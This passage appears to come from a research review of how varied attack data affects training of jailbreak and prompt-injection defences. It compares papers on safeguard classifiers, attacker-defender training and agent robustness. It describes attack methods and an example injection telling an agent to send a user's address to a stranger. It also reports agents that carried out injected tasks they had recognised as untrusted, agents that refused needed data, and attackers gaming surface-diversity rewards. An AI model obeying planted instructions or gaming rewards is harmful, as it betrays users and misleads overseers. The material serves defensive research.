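More varied replies were associated with a lower attack success rate (ASR). Hajra and colleagues attribute the improvement to broader coverage of failure modes, but they did not test the link between the diversity scores and ASR. With only three sets of replies, a score unrelated to ASR would put them in this order by chance one time in six. All nine diversity measures rank the sets in the same order for this model and these prompts, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one measure over another.

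PDPS also finds more unsafe replies. Across four models and four sets of prompts, it got at least one unsafe reply for 96% of prompts on average, compared with 70% for independent sampling and 61% for diverse beam search. Giving each method the same budget of 64 replies per prompt does not equalize the number of unsafe replies available for training. A fairer test would use the same number of unsafe replies to the same prompts from each method.

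These results are only indirect evidence about prompt corpora. Training on many unsafe replies to a direct question about a film's ending may teach the guide to recognize more ways of giving the ending away without teaching it to recognize a quiz or a translated request. Hajra and colleagues evaluated the tuned models by repeated sampling, not with new prompt tactics, and did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

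### Does varied data help a classifier with new failures?

The strongest evidence that variety has limits comes from safeguard classifiers. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on about 85,000 conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure that they had deliberately left out of the training data. These included jailbreaks, extreme flattery, insecure code, scheming, and deception about tool use.

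Each classifier's threshold was set to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations. At that threshold, a classifier based on Gemma 2 9B caught 91% of familiar unsafe conversations but only 39% of the new failures on average. It caught 46% of the jailbreaks and none of the insecure code.

Feng and colleagues next asked whether more varied training data would close this gap. They could not simply add six of the failure types to the training data and test on the seventh, because some types resemble each other. Training on either kind of tool deception, for instance, helped with the other. An improvement on the seventh type might therefore come from one similar type, with the other five adding nothing.

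They therefore compared two figures for each type of failure. For the "union", they trained six classifiers, each on the original data plus a different one of the other six types, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the classifiers flagged it. For "all-but-one", they trained one classifier on the original data plus all six other types.

Suppose a classifier trained on flattery catches 30% of the scheming conversations, one trained on insecure code catches a different 20%, and those trained on the other four types catch none, for a combined 50%. If a single classifier trained on all six types also catches 50%, combining the types has added nothing over training on them separately. If it catches 70%, it has learned something more general from the combination.

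The combined classifier did much better than the union on scheming and hidden tool use, but the two performed similarly on most of the other types. Feng and colleagues conclude that diversity helps with some new failures but not reliably, and that developers should not depend on it alone.

The comparison may understate the benefit of variety. Each of the six classifiers flags 1% of familiar harmless conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the combined classifier flags only 1%. Matching the union with fewer false alarms would be an improvement. But the combined classifier trained on more examples than any of the six, so some of its gains may come from quantity rather than variety.

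Variety in this experiment means the number of failure types in the training data. Feng and colleagues compare the training sets by composition and do not relate the results to a diversity score such as self-BLEU or embedding distance. Most of the failure types concern the assistant's behaviour, so the results apply only partly to a corpus of attack prompts.

They had more success combining the classifier with detectors that measure how unfamiliar a conversation is, which raised the average share of new failures caught from 39% to 46%. But one version with a detector flagged 98% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding just 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced that to 8%. A test of harmless requests therefore needs to include unfamiliar ones, since a system can look well calibrated on ordinary traffic and still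 flag nearly everything in another language.

In *GuardNet*, a small, company-led project, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) built a lightweight attack detector through a series of versions and credit much of its improvement to more diverse examples. They report no diversity score, and successive versions changed the data sources, the amount of data and the training settings. After they added four sources chosen for their adversarial variety, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.87 to 0.74 on their 50-prompt test. With so few prompts, neither the gains nor the losses are good evidence about variety.

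### Training attackers and defenders together

A fixed training corpus can't adapt to what the defender has learned. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) instead train groups of attackers and defenders against each other. Most of their experiments are about code review, where the attackers hide known security weaknesses in changes to real applications and the defenders try to detect them. An attack earns a reward only if the weakness can be exploited when the code runs, which removes most of the uncertainty about whether the attack worked.

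The full method uses four attackers and four defenders. It compares each one's result with that of a peer facing the same task, then reinforces whichever did better. On four applications not used in training, the resulting reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training against a fixed attacker gave 60.8%, so an adapting opponent appears to help.

Pahwa and colleagues also compared two ways to use a budget of 2,000 attack attempts. The full method gave each model 500 distinct tasks. The alternative, which reached 62.4%, gave each model 250 tasks and two attempts at each. They attribute the difference to "coverage", meaning the number of distinct training tasks rather than the share of a taxonomy. The gap narrowed from 3.5 points to 1.2 as larger budgets gave both versions more tasks.

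They say only that this pattern is consistent with their explanation. A larger budget also means more training, so their control does not isolate coverage as the cause. The number of tasks can't fully explain the scores either. A version that saw as many distinct tasks as the full method, but did not compare peers on the same task, scored 62.5%, almost the same as the version with half as many tasks.

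A separate experiment tested diversity more directly by removing two features of the full method, which regularly replaces its weakest models and favours those that hide weaknesses in different ways from their peers. Without these features, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 63.6% over 12 runs, and the number of concealment strategies in use, out of six, fell from 5.4 to 3.2. This is one of the few experiments to report both tactic variety and an outcome on unseen data, but it compares only two conditions. The number of runs that collapsed into trivial or repetitive behaviour also rose from 1 to 5, so a few failed runs may account for much of the loss.

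Pahwa and colleagues then applied the method to jailbreaks, with attackers that rewrite harmful prompts and defenders that decide which prompts to block. They evaluated the resulting safeguard classifiers on 1,725 prompts from WildGuardTest, using a judge that had not supplied the training rewards. They also checked how many of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest the system refused.

| Safeguard | ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
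|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Trained on a fixed corpus | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| One attacker and one defender | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Groups, without comparing peers on the same task | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Full method | 4.6% | 3.8% |

The classifier trained with the full method had half the attack success rate (ASR) of the one trained on a fixed corpus, and their refusal rates on harmless prompts differed by less than one prompt in 250. The lower ASR therefore can't be explained by the classifier blocking more of everything.

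Comparing one pair with the full method doesn't show that variety was responsible, because the two differ in the number of attackers, the opponents each defender meets and the way training assigns credit. Pahwa and colleagues did run an experiment that removes diversity, but they ran it on code reviewers. WildGuardTest is also a fixed set of 1,725 prompts, so a new attacker trained against the finished classifier might find weaknesses that the test misses.

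## Training tests on agents facing prompt injection

An agent facing prompt injection often can't refuse outright, as a model facing a jailbreak can, because the web page or email that contains the planted instruction also contains information the user needs. The agent has to ignore the instruction and still finish the task, so researchers in this setting measure usefulness as well as robustness.

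Most of the evidence on training agents with varied attacks comes from two papers by He and colleagues, one on PIPETTE and one on RETA. Both argue that an attacker with a high success rate can supply poor training data, and that training on more varied attacks makes agents more robust. The comparisons behind these claims are small, and the corpora being compared differ in more than variety.

### Measuring robustness and usefulness together

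Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest ticket on a cinema's web page, where someone has planted an instruction to send the user's address to a stranger. An agent that stops at the first suspicious sentence sends nothing, but the user has no ticket. Both papers therefore report three figures:

- ASR is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the injected task.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which it finishes the user's task.
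- Benign utility is the share of tasks it finishes when there is no injection.

An agent can also book the ticket and send the address in the same run, which counts towards both of the first two figures. Developers really want to know how often the agent finishes the user's task and ignores the injection. Neither paper gives this share for its main results, but the published figures put limits on it:

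utility under attack − ASR ≤ share ≤ the smaller of utility under attack and 1 − ASR

The table applies these limits to four defended agents. SecOPD and Meta-SecAlign are earlier training methods. The Qwen3.6-27B figures come from one adaptive attack, and the Qwen3-4B figures are averages over six.

| Agent and defence | Utility under attack | ASR | Finishes the task and ignores the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
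| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 92.5% | 30.0% | 62.5% to 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 90.0% | 5.0% | 85.0% to 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Meta-SecAlign | 69.2% | 12.5% | 56.7% to 69.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, RETA | 55.8% | 2.9% | 52.9% to 55.8% |

PIPETTE is clearly better than SecOPD on this measure, despite slightly lower utility. RETA has a much lower ASR than Meta-SecAlign but scores slightly worse on the combined measure because it leaves more user tasks unfinished. A developer might still prefer RETA if a hijacked agent could do more damage than an unfinished task.

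He and colleagues read some of RETA's failures. In some runs, the agent treated all outside data as unsafe, including details it needed for the user's task. In others, it correctly described the injected task as untrusted but carried it out anyway.

### A stronger attacker and a weaker defender

The PIPETTE paper (He et al.) tests whether the attacker that succeeds most often also supplies the best training data. It uses RL-Hammer and PISmith, two attackers that learn by reinforcement learning (RL), and runs both on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. Each pair combines a user's task with an injected one.

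They kept every injection that worked and trained the target agent on them in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learned to repeat the actions it had taken when the data contained no injection. In RL, it chose its own actions and earned a reward only if it finished the user's task without doing the injected one.

They then tested each trained agent with three attacks that were not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed set of injections. The other two are adaptive searches that get about 250 tries per task pair. TAP expands a tree of rewrites and drops weak branches, while a genetic search repeatedly alters earlier candidates. The worst-case ASR below is the success rate of whichever attack did best on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo. The table also includes PIPETTE's own attacker. "Training pairs broken" is the share of the 560 pairs on which the attacker succeeded at least once.

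| Target and attacker | Training pairs broken | Working injections | Worst-case ASR after RL | Worst-case ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
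| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 41.07% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke more training pairs than RL-Hammer on both models, but its injections produced the weaker defender in three of the four comparisons. Only one of those gaps is large. The others amount to one or two of the 40 test pairs, each worth 2.5 percentage points.

The large gap, on Qwen3-4B after RL, is 19 pairs against 11. A standard test that treats the two results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06. Comparing the agents pair by pair could give a clearer answer, but He and colleagues report only the totals. Every worst-case ASR in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that they trained one agent per setting. If so, some of the gap could be variation between training runs.

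How the agent was trained mattered at least as much as the attacker. On the same PISmith injections, Qwen3-4B had a worst-case attack success rate of 47.5% after reinforcement learning and 12.5% after fine-tuning.

### Did the safer agents simply do less?

An agent that gets worse at using its tools may also get worse at carrying out injected tasks, so a low ASR can be a side effect of lost ability. The next table shows how many of 97 clean AgentDojo tasks each agent finished.

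| Source of training attacks | Qwen3-4B, RL | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B, RL | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 61.9% | 61.9% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| RL-Hammer | 54.6% | 49.5% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| PISmith | 60.8% | 53.6% | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| PIPETTE | 59.8% | 58.8% | 35.1% | 29.9% |

Of the Qwen3-4B agents trained with RL, the one trained on PISmith's injections was less robust than the one trained on RL-Hammer's, but it finished six more clean tasks. RL-Hammer's advantage in robustness might therefore come partly from the agent losing some of its ability to do tasks. In an extreme case, the Llama agent fine-tuned on RL-Hammer's injections had a worst-case ASR of only 15.0% but finished just 15.5% of clean tasks.

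The same explanation doesn't fit PIPETTE's results. Training on its injections produced the most robust agent in all four settings, and those agents also finished the highest number of clean tasks in three of them. In the fourth, PIPETTE's agent finished only one clean task fewer than PISmith's.

### Is variety the reason?

PIPETTE's attacker had the highest success rate and the most working injections, so these results don't show that a high success rate makes an attacker worse for training. On Qwen3-4B, ranking the attackers by success rate would have identified the best one, but it would also have put PISmith above RL-Hammer, whose injections produced the more robust agent after RL.

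He et al. suggest that PISmith and RL-Hammer repeated a few tactics on more and more tasks, because explainability scores on ChatInject kept improving only for PIPETTE as the corpora grew. However, they trained agents only on the finished corpora. Training an agent at each corpus size would show whether robustness levels off when the score does.

The corpora also differ in how the attackers sampled tasks. RL-Hammer and PISmith used 4 task pairs per training step, and PIPETTE used 12. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE sampled each of the 560 pairs more than five times on average, while the other two sampled each pair less than twice. This could have given PIPETTE a wider range of tasks as well as tactics. On Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 230 pairs, compared with 153 for PISmith.

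On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE and PISmith broke nearly the same number of task pairs (395 and 385), but worst-case ASR after RL was 20.0% for PIPETTE and 47.5% for PISmith. This is probably the paper's best evidence that something other than the range of tasks matters, although PIPETTE's corpus was still about 16% larger. A simple follow-up would be to train agents on equal numbers of injections per task pair from each attacker.

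The paper gives less evidence about surface scores. As He and colleagues note, RL-Hammer's designers found that their attacker could earn rewards for low word overlap or embedding distance by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text. PISmith rewards less predictable wording, but reduces that reward once its attacks succeed often enough. These are good reasons to distrust surface scores as rewards. But He and colleagues do not report self-BLEU or embedding distance for the three finished corpora, so we can't tell whether either score would have ranked the trained agents correctly.

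They also acknowledge that low tactic coverage may not be the only cause of the mismatch. The explainability score is weak support because they used it to reward the attacker that scores best on it.

### Training on two templates

A result in the RETA paper seems to show that narrow training made an agent less safe. He et al. fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on hand-written injection templates and on injections from RL-Hammer, which clustered on two AgentDojo templates, ImportantMsgs and ToolKnow. After this training, the attack success rate on InjecAgent, which uses a different family of injections, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis cite this rise as evidence that a concentrated corpus harms the defender.

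The comparison can't show that adding the clustered injections caused the rise, because the 25.7% starting point matches the rate the PIPETTE paper gives for the model with no adversarial training. Isolating the effect of RL-Hammer's injections would require comparing the agent with one fine-tuned on the hand-written templates alone. The rise is also modest, at 21 of 420 cases.

The average ASR over all five tested families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but this doesn't establish a broad improvement, because ImportantMsgs and ToolKnow are two of the five. If training had reduced both of them to zero, the two remaining families besides InjecAgent would have an average ASR of about 34%, barely below their original 36%. The averages also fit a gain spread evenly over the four families other than InjecAgent, which would have very different implications for whether narrow training generalises.

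He and colleagues then added reasoning to the fine-tuning examples. Before each action, the agent had to look for attempts to redirect it and check that the action followed from the user's request. The average ASR over the five families dropped from 19.6% to 4.2%, and the success rate of the genetic search dropped from 40.0% to 27.5%. The agent also finished 54.6% of clean tasks, up from 49.5%. This suggests that changing how an agent responds to attacks can make it more robust without adding new tactics to the corpus.

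### Rewarding unfamiliar tactics

He and colleagues also compared RL-Hammer with and without RETA's dictionary reward. They trained a new defender on the injections from each 50-step phase and tested it with ChatInject. A lower explainability score here means less familiar tactics.

| Attacker | Explainability, first phase → last | ChatInject ASR, first phase → last |
|---|---|---|
| Without dictionary reward | 0.797 → 0.860 | 20% → 25% |
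| With dictionary reward | 0.777 → 0.659 | 50% → 20% |

The tactics became less familiar and the defenders more robust over training with the reward, while both trends reversed without it. But the final defender trained with the reward was no more robust than the first one trained without it, and the two final defenders differed by only five percentage points.

Tactic variety does not easily explain the results of the first phases. Their explainability scores were almost the same, but one defender had an ASR of 50% and the other 20%. Across the four phases in the table, the correlation between the score and ASR is only about 0.15. The attackers may have collected different numbers of injections in the first phase, or injections of different strength. All four rates are multiples of 5%, so the test set may have been small. He and colleagues say only that lower explainability "coincides" with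 lower ASR.

A separate experiment used RL to train the defender on either hand-written attacks or attacks generated by RETA. The defender trained on hand-written attacks had an average ASR of 26.0% on the five fixed families and 50.0% against the genetic search. With generated attacks, the rates were 4.2% and 17.5%. The full method, which adds reasoning and separate rewards for safety and usefulness, lowered them to 2.9% and 7.5%.

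The generated attacks helped, but their variety may not be the only reason. The hand-written attacks had succeeded only 6% to 17% of the time on the undefended model, whereas every generated attack in the corpus had worked at least once. Training on stronger attacks could have improved the agent even if they used no more tactics than the hand-written ones.

### How hard the test attacks were

A narrow training corpus can seem sufficient if the test attacks are weak. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of SecAlign, whose developers fine-tuned a model on two simple types of attack and reported that it resisted stronger, unseen ones. Adaptive attackers later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign.

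Two sets of tests gave very different results for Meta-SecAlign. In the RETA paper, six adaptive attacks had an average success rate against it of 12.5% on Qwen3-4B and 5.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Damianakis and Psounis cite another study in which adaptive attackers achieved success rates of at least 95%. The attackers and their budgets differed, but a gap this large suggests that RETA's tests may have missed many weaknesses.

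PIPETTE's tests have a similar limitation. Its adaptive searches used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the injections. On the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on only 7.5% of the 40 pairs and the genetic search on 17.5%. He and colleagues chose those pairs because fixed attacks already worked on them against Qwen3-4B, so they are difficult cases for Qwen3-4B but not necessarily for Llama. Success rates on these pairs also aren't estimates for ordinary tasks.

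The choice of test cases may also explain why the two papers report different attack success rates (ASRs) for similar agents. Both papers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on injections from RL-Hammer, and both of the resulting agents finished 49.5% of clean tasks. The genetic search succeeded on 40.0% of pairs in the RETA paper, while no attack succeeded on more than 15.0% in the PIPETTE paper. However, RETA's training corpus also contained hand-written templates, and the papers used different rules to choose their 40 test pairs, so their ASRs can't be compared directly.

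Fixed attacks make defences look even better. Plain RL on PIPETTE's injections cut ChatInject's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 46.2% to 3.6% of 420 cases. But the strongest of the three attacks still succeeded on 20.0% of the 40 selected pairs.

PIPETTE's full training method adds reasoning checks and a reward for each token the agent writes. On the same corpus, it reduced the ChatInject rate further, to 1.4%, and raised the share of clean tasks finished from 59.8% to 64.9%. Using the genetic search, He and colleagues also tested the full method on three other models.

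| Model | ASR before PIPETTE | ASR after PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

These large improvements extend to models that were much easier to attack. But they combine the effects of the corpus and the training method, so they can't show how much of the gain came from varied tactics. He and colleagues also ran the attacker only once, before training the defender, so the corpus would have missed any weaknesses that appeared only in the trained agent.

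The test tasks were also partly familiar because AgentDyn extends AgentDojo. The training and test tasks share some tools and some attacker goals, such as transferring money. An independent team could run a tougher check with a different benchmark and a stronger attacker.

### What AI laboratories report

Large AI developers also say variety matters for training against prompt injection. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6. They say a strong attacker should produce different types of attack even for the same goal and environment, which would let developers train at length against one attacker instead of building many specialised ones.

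OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders that learned at the same time, so that it would not overfit to the quirks of one model. According to Damianakis and Psounis, GPT-Red had collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against one defender. They also say that OpenAI judged the diversity of the attacks by inspection. OpenAI had seen attacks narrow before, in the 2024 work of Beutel and colleagues.

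OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post announcing the system, claims that improving defenders force the attacker to find stronger and more diverse attacks. The reward would lead to stronger attacks but might not lead to more diverse ones, since an attacker could rely on one tactic until it stops working and then switch to another. The claim fits the results of Tava and of Liu and colleagues, whose attackers lost less diversity against defenders that kept learning. The post gives no diversity or coverage figure that readers could use to check the claim for GPT‑Red.

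The post reports large gains in robustness. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which appear in the user's own message. Success rates for attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but were below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says the model's normal capabilities were unaffected.

The 0.05% figure is hard to interpret without knowing which tactics GPT-Red used. It is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, so tactics it rarely tries barely affect the figure. GPT-Red also supplied attacks for the model's training, which makes it a less demanding test than a new attacker would be.

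Google DeepMind has taken a similar approach. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of adaptive attacks that the company runs continuously against its Gemini models. Damianakis and Psounis report that the company trains Gemini on a broad variety of attacks because a model trained on hand-written ones may not generalise.

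They also summarise the company's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model. The company's red-teaming system earns a reward for finding different manipulation techniques, not for rewording old ones. RETA and PIPETTE have the same aim. But according to Damianakis and Psounis, the report doesn't include its division of strategies or any coverage numbers, so outsiders can't compare its attacks with another developer's.

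Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis also summarise, warns that good results on fixed sets of known attacks can be misleading. It also reports that early versions of the model, trained to recognise injections in tool results, unexpectedly became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the conversation.

In that case, the training data seems to have lacked variety in where injections appear. A tactic score could easily miss this. PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use, classifies injections by how their text is constructed, not by how they reach the model, so a corpus could cover all 132 of its sub-techniques without including a single injection in pasted text.
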